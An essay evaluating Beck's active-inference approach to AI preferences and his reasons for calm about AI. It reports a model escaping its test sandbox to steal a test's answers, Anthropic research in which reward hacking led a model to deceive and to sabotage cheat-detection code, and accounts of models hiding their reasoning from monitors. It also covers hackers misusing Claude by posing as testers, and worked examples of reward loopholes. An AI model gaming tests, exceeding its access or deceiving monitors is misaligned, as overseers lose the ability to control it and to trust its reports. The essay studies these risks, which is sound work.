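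With a 10% target, the AI does best by leaving hunger at 10%. Without the entropy term, it would do best by feeding everyone, but only because most people in the example already have enough to eat. In a region where 60% of people are hungry, the same rule would lead the AI to starve the rest.

Moving the target from 10% to 9% gives the AI very little incentive to act, since it loses only 0.0006 if it changes nothing. An order to end hunger sets the target to zero. Because the logarithm of zero is minus infinity, no finite loss elsewhere could then outweigh the slightest chance of one hungry person. The best thing about Beck's proposal is that its small change avoids this extreme incentive.

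### What a small change can miss

The bottom row of the table shows a serious drawback. An AI that copies the present state of the world also works to keep the harms in it. If good harvests reduced hunger to 2%, the AI's score would fall by 0.0425, and it would have a reason to push hunger back up to 9%. A designer could treat 9% as a ceiling instead, but would then be writing part of the reward by hand.

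A small change in a statistic can also be achieved by terrible means. If 100 of 1,000 people are hungry, feeding ten of them lowers the rate to 9%, but so would the deaths of eleven of them, which would leave 89 hungry people out of 989. Beck wants the distribution to cover all the relevant statistics, and including the death rate would close this loophole. The AI would still have no reason to protect anything that nobody had measured.

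Including actions, as Beck does, provides some further protection. If people take a certain action once in a million opportunities, its log probability is about −13.8, so an AI that scored actions by log probability would have a strong reason to avoid it. Killing people to reduce hunger would score badly, but so would a good new idea, because people have rarely tried that either. Statistics on human behavior are also little help in judging actions that only a machine can take.

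Evaluating each change is difficult. To detect a fall in hunger from 10% to 9%, researchers would need to survey about 7,000 randomly chosen people before the change and another 7,000 after it for the difference to be twice its standard error. Detecting rare side effects would require larger surveys, and slow ones might appear only after several more changes. Small steps make an AI safer if people notice any harm before the next step and can still undo it.

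Beck's proposal only partly avoids a problem he raised a month earlier, that behaviour reflects a mix of beliefs and values. An AI can reproduce a 10% hunger rate without knowing whether greed, ignorance or drought causes it. But then the distribution p* records what happens, and nobody has shown that people want it. Whoever edits the distribution decides to aim for 9% and not 11%.

People will disagree about those edits, and pooled statistics can hide the disagreement. In the tutorial by Shen and colleagues, Mitchell Gordon describes a system for judging whether online comments are toxic. Users choose what kinds of people should sit on a "jury", and the system predicts how each juror would vote. The users' juries reversed 14% of the decisions made by a standard classifier trained on combined labels, mostly on divisive subjects such as racism and the police. People are likely to disagree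 at least as much about which human outcomes to change and who should lose out. Beck's statistics could give an AI a starting point, but people would still need something like his exchange of beliefs to agree on which changes to make.

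## How worried is Beck about AI, and do the reasons hold?

Beck worries more about what people will do with AI than about what AI will do by itself. He said so near the end of his January 2026 interview with Machine Learning Street Talk, when Tim Scarfe asked how policymakers should make sense of all the conflicting claims. Beck first warned that the question was well outside his expertise. The threat he had in mind was someone building a computer virus that takes down the internet. He doesn't expect AI to become conscious and turn on people, for four reasons:

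- AI isn't advanced enough.
- People specify the systems' goals, and will probably do so for a very long time.
- People will always keep the systems under review.
- Developers will at first release them in restricted domains and watch closely what they do.

He also fears that people who hand their thinking to machines will become dumber, until all they do is approve or reject what the machines produce. To make the hopeful case, he compares AI to the tractor. By his rough figures, 99% of people once worked in agriculture and about 2% do now, which freed the rest for more interesting things. But the tractor took over physical labour, and Beck's fear is about thinking, so the comparison doesn't address it. He also says that AI will be like the tractor at least initially, and that nobody knows about 100 years from now. He calls himself a techno-optimist, but says his optimism is more about humans,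 who he believes are too curious to stop trying to understand things, than about AI.

This fear is in some tension with the four reasons. Beck is reassured that people will keep setting goals and checking results, but he also wants to avoid a world in which they do little else.

He also thinks artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a misnomer, and would rather have "collective specialized intelligences". His models are the brain and the city of London, where specialised parts achieve together what none could alone. But the brain and the city each have very general abilities as a whole. Beck is describing how to build a capable system, without setting any limit on what it could do.

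### Is AI still not that advanced?

Later results have made that remark look wrong. According to OpenAI's *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence*, a model whose training began on 28 August 2026 had resolved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the most famous in mathematics, and more than 100 other long-standing problems by 21 September. In October OpenAI published results on 372 of the roughly 4,000 problems it had tried. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer 2026) puts full solutions at 63% and solutions to special cases at another 27%. Mills (2026) reports in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* that an Anthropic mathematician has since used an unreleased version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis.

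In April 2025 Beck had set a different standard, saying he would not call a language model intelligent until it produced something really new rather than a recombination of its training data. One test case is the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus, which OpenAI's model proved in every dimension. The key to the proof was a newly constructed auxiliary equation, according to a Chinese news report by 杨 (2026), *OpenAI 宣布斩获三项重大科学突破，涉及数学猜想、计算机算法及千禧年难题*. Beck's own examples of invention, such as the aeroplane made from a wing and an engine, are combinations, so it's hard to see what more he could ask for, even if the equation also combines older ideas.

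The evidence is more mixed on his hope that AI will improve people's understanding. OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*, published with the proof in October 2026, calls the manuscripts a form of raw research data. The company asked outside experts to organise groups to understand the manuscripts. People now have to make sense of proofs they didn't find, which could lead to the partnership Beck hopes for or the dependence he fears.

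Beck offered AI's low level of ability as a reason not to worry. That reason no longer holds, even though skill at mathematics doesn't give a model goals of its own and a proof is much easier to check than a plan for running a warehouse.

### Do AI systems do what they are told?

Beck says that algorithms do what people tell them to, and that things will probably be fine as long as people specify and understand the objective. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of an unreleased model with its guardrails switched off. Willison (2026) recounts in *OpenAI’s accidental cyberattack against Hugging Face is science fiction that happened* how the model broke out of its test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to steal the test's answers.

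Nobody told the model to attack Hugging Face, but it was taking a test, and stealing the answers is one way to score well. Beck would probably blame whoever set the test, as he blames whoever gives the order to end world hunger. That blame may be fair, but it doesn't make the model any safer. His reassurance depends on people understanding the objective well enough to foresee its consequences, and OpenAI's staff did not foresee this attack.

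Even if designers choose the right objective and understand it perfectly, the trained system may acquire a different goal, a failure called goal misgeneralisation. Suppose designers reward a robot for taking parcels to the loading bay, and in 999 out of 1,000 training warehouses the bay has the only yellow door. A robot that has learned to head for yellow doors misses only 0.1% of the reward, so training hardly corrects it. In a new warehouse where the yellow door leads to a freezer, it will deliver every parcel to the freezer.

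Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported a more troubling result in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025). They gave a language model documents describing ways to cheat on programming tasks, then trained it on real tasks where the cheats earned reward. The model learned to cheat, but it also began to deceive people and sabotage work, which the training did not reward. When the researchers asked it to help with code for detecting such cheating, it tried to sabotage the code about 12% of the time. When they told the model during training that cheating was acceptable, it still cheated, but most of the other misbehaviour disappeared.

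The researchers planted the knowledge of the cheats, so the experiment can't show how often this happens in ordinary training. But it is direct evidence against Beck's claim, because the same rewards produced models with very different tendencies, and nobody could have predicted the difference by reading the reward function.

### Would written preferences solve the problem?

Steven Byrnes, who studies how to align AI that works like a brain, argues in *Foom & Doom 2* that reward functions will become more dangerous. Today's language models get most of their abilities, along with human-like habits, by imitating human text. Byrnes expects future agents to get their desires from a reward function that programmers write in code and the agent follows literally. Such an agent could learn exactly what people want by watching them, without wanting any of it itself.

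Byrnes has made this case against David Silver and Richard Sutton, two pioneers of reinforcement learning, but some of it also applies to Beck. Beck wants robots to learn the physics of their surroundings instead of relying on copied human movements, so they would lose whatever good habits imitation brings. His plan to estimate an AI's goals from human outcomes would put some human content back, but only as statistics.

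Explicit preferences do help with goal misgeneralisation. If the planner reads the preferred outcome distribution directly, training on rewards can't replace it. An active-inference robot might still believe that every yellow door leads to a loading bay, but it would correct that belief the first time one led to the freezer. The same discovery wouldn't correct a robot that wants yellow doors, because what it wants doesn't depend on where they lead.

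The advantage shrinks if the agent is too large to evaluate every plan. Designers would then probably train a network to guess which plans will score well, and the network could learn the wrong lesson, as the yellow-door robot did. If it did, the written preferences would no longer describe what the agent pursues.

Written preferences can also have loopholes. Suppose the warehouse robot that prefers a reading of "clear" 90% of the time could tape a photograph of an empty corridor over its lens. The reading would always be "clear", so ambiguity would be zero and risk would be −ln 0.9, or about 0.11. That is lower than the 0.31 for the lit corridor, so the robot would choose the photograph. A designer could instead write the preference over the real state of the path, but then the robot's behaviour would depend on how it has learned to recognise a clear path.

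Beck sees another danger in AI systems that run laboratories. He sees no major obstacle to automating experiments, but he would add safety constraints because the most informative experiment might be to set off a nuclear weapon. He doesn't think this is the biggest issue. It still seems serious, because an active-inference agent adds the information it expects to gain to the value of the outcome, so enough expected information could outweigh a terrible outcome.

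For example, if the preferred distribution gives "something breaks" a probability of 1 in 1,000, breaking something carries a penalty of ln 1,000, or about 6.91. An experiment that picks out the right answer from 1,024 equally likely ones gains ln 1,024, or about 6.93, in information. If nothing else affected the choice, the agent would break the thing to get the answer. The same calculation could lead Beck's robot to kick the beach ball. A large enough gain in information can outweigh any finite penalty, so a limit on experiments has to be a flat prohibition.

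Wen (2025), in *A Framework for Inherently Safer AGI through Language-Mediated Active Inference*, proposes combining active inference with language models, so that agents hold their beliefs in ordinary language and people can oversee them directly. Writing preferences in ordinary language too would partly answer Byrnes's complaint about code, since a reader can apply common sense to a sentence. But the reader would be a language model, with whatever tendencies it acquired in training, and Beck distrusts language as a common format.

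### Can people keep an eye on it?

Perrigo (2026) reports in *The OpenAI Hack Is Fueling a New Fight Over Open-Source AI* that OpenAI's employees didn't notice the attack on Hugging Face for several days. Reviewing a system doesn't help much if the reviewers learn of an attack only after it has happened.

Review may also be getting harder. Mills cites more than two dozen sources who say that many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believe their companies can safely release their strongest models. They also say that these models have been difficult or impossible to contain in internal tests, and that the most advanced have sometimes hidden their reasoning or written a false account of it for monitors. Anonymous accounts can't establish how often this happens, but both companies' replies are consistent with a serious problem. OpenAI said new safety requirements could slow its releases,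 and Anthropic said it may slow down or hold back even at a cost.

Beck could fairly answer that this is how review is supposed to work, since the companies are withholding the models. That would support his forecast that people will keep checking AI systems, but his conclusion also requires the checks to work.

Restricted release has a similar weakness, because a restricted domain protects people only from a system that can't get out of it. OpenAI hadn't released the model that attacked Hugging Face and was running it in an offline environment. CBS News' *The OpenAI-Hugging Face hack was just the beginning, experts say* quotes an expert who concluded that what happens inside leading AI companies now affects everyone outside them. Beck's reason is much more convincing for a robot that clears vegetation on a solar farm than for a model that can get onto the internet on its own.

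### Malicious people

Beck has good evidence that misuse is a real danger. In *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), Anthropic reported that hackers it linked to the Chinese state used Claude to target about 30 organisations and broke into a few. The AI did an estimated 80–90% of the work. The hackers got it to cooperate partly by posing as security testers. Misuse is harder to prevent with models that anyone can download. Perrigo notes that people can sometimes remove these models' guardrails and that developers can hardly take a model back once it is online.

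Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award-winning computer scientist who founded the safety organisation LawZero, now ranks the dangers in much the same order as Beck. In an interview with Robert Wiblin recorded in April 2026, Bengio said that a small group using AI to seize power is probably even more likely than people losing control of AI. But his reason differs from Beck's. Bengio now sees a technical way to prevent loss of control, so Beck can't cite his ranking as a reason for calm unless somebody builds that safeguard.

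Bengio also pointed out that a malicious person could remove an AI's guardrails and tell it to fend for itself. Worrying about malicious people is therefore a reason to worry about rogue machines too. A model's skill at hacking makes both more dangerous.

### AI systems that only predict

Bengio's safeguard starts from a machine that makes predictions but has no goals. Beck considers such machines safe but wants AI that can act for people. Relying on predictors would also leave people picking outcomes from a list, which is close to the role he fears for them.

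Beck and Bengio disagree about which machines only predict. Beck told Machine Learning Street Talk in December 2025 that people don't credit current algorithms with intentions because they know the algorithms can only predict. Bengio thinks today's models pick up implicit goals in both main stages of training, including the one where they learn to predict human text. He would train a model to estimate the probability that a statement is true, instead of guessing what a person would say next. Bengio has the better argument here, because a model that predicts what a liar would say has to produce lies.

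An honest predictor could first serve as a guardrail for other AI agents. It would estimate the probability that a proposed action causes harm, and the system would block the action if that probability was too high. The threshold would have to be very low, because small risks add up. If an agent takes 1,000 actions, each with an independent 1 in 10,000 chance of causing serious harm, the chance that at least one causes serious harm is about 9.5%.

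Bengio proposes to later turn the predictor into an agent by asking it how likely each action is to achieve both the user's goal and a safety goal. That would answer Beck's objection about automation. Like Beck's design, it would keep the model of the world separate from the goals, and Bengio would share Beck's problem of stating the safety goal correctly. Bengio told Wiblin that he had mathematical guarantees for the predictor but had not yet published them. LawZero had raised about $35 million, and a full-scale version would cost billions.
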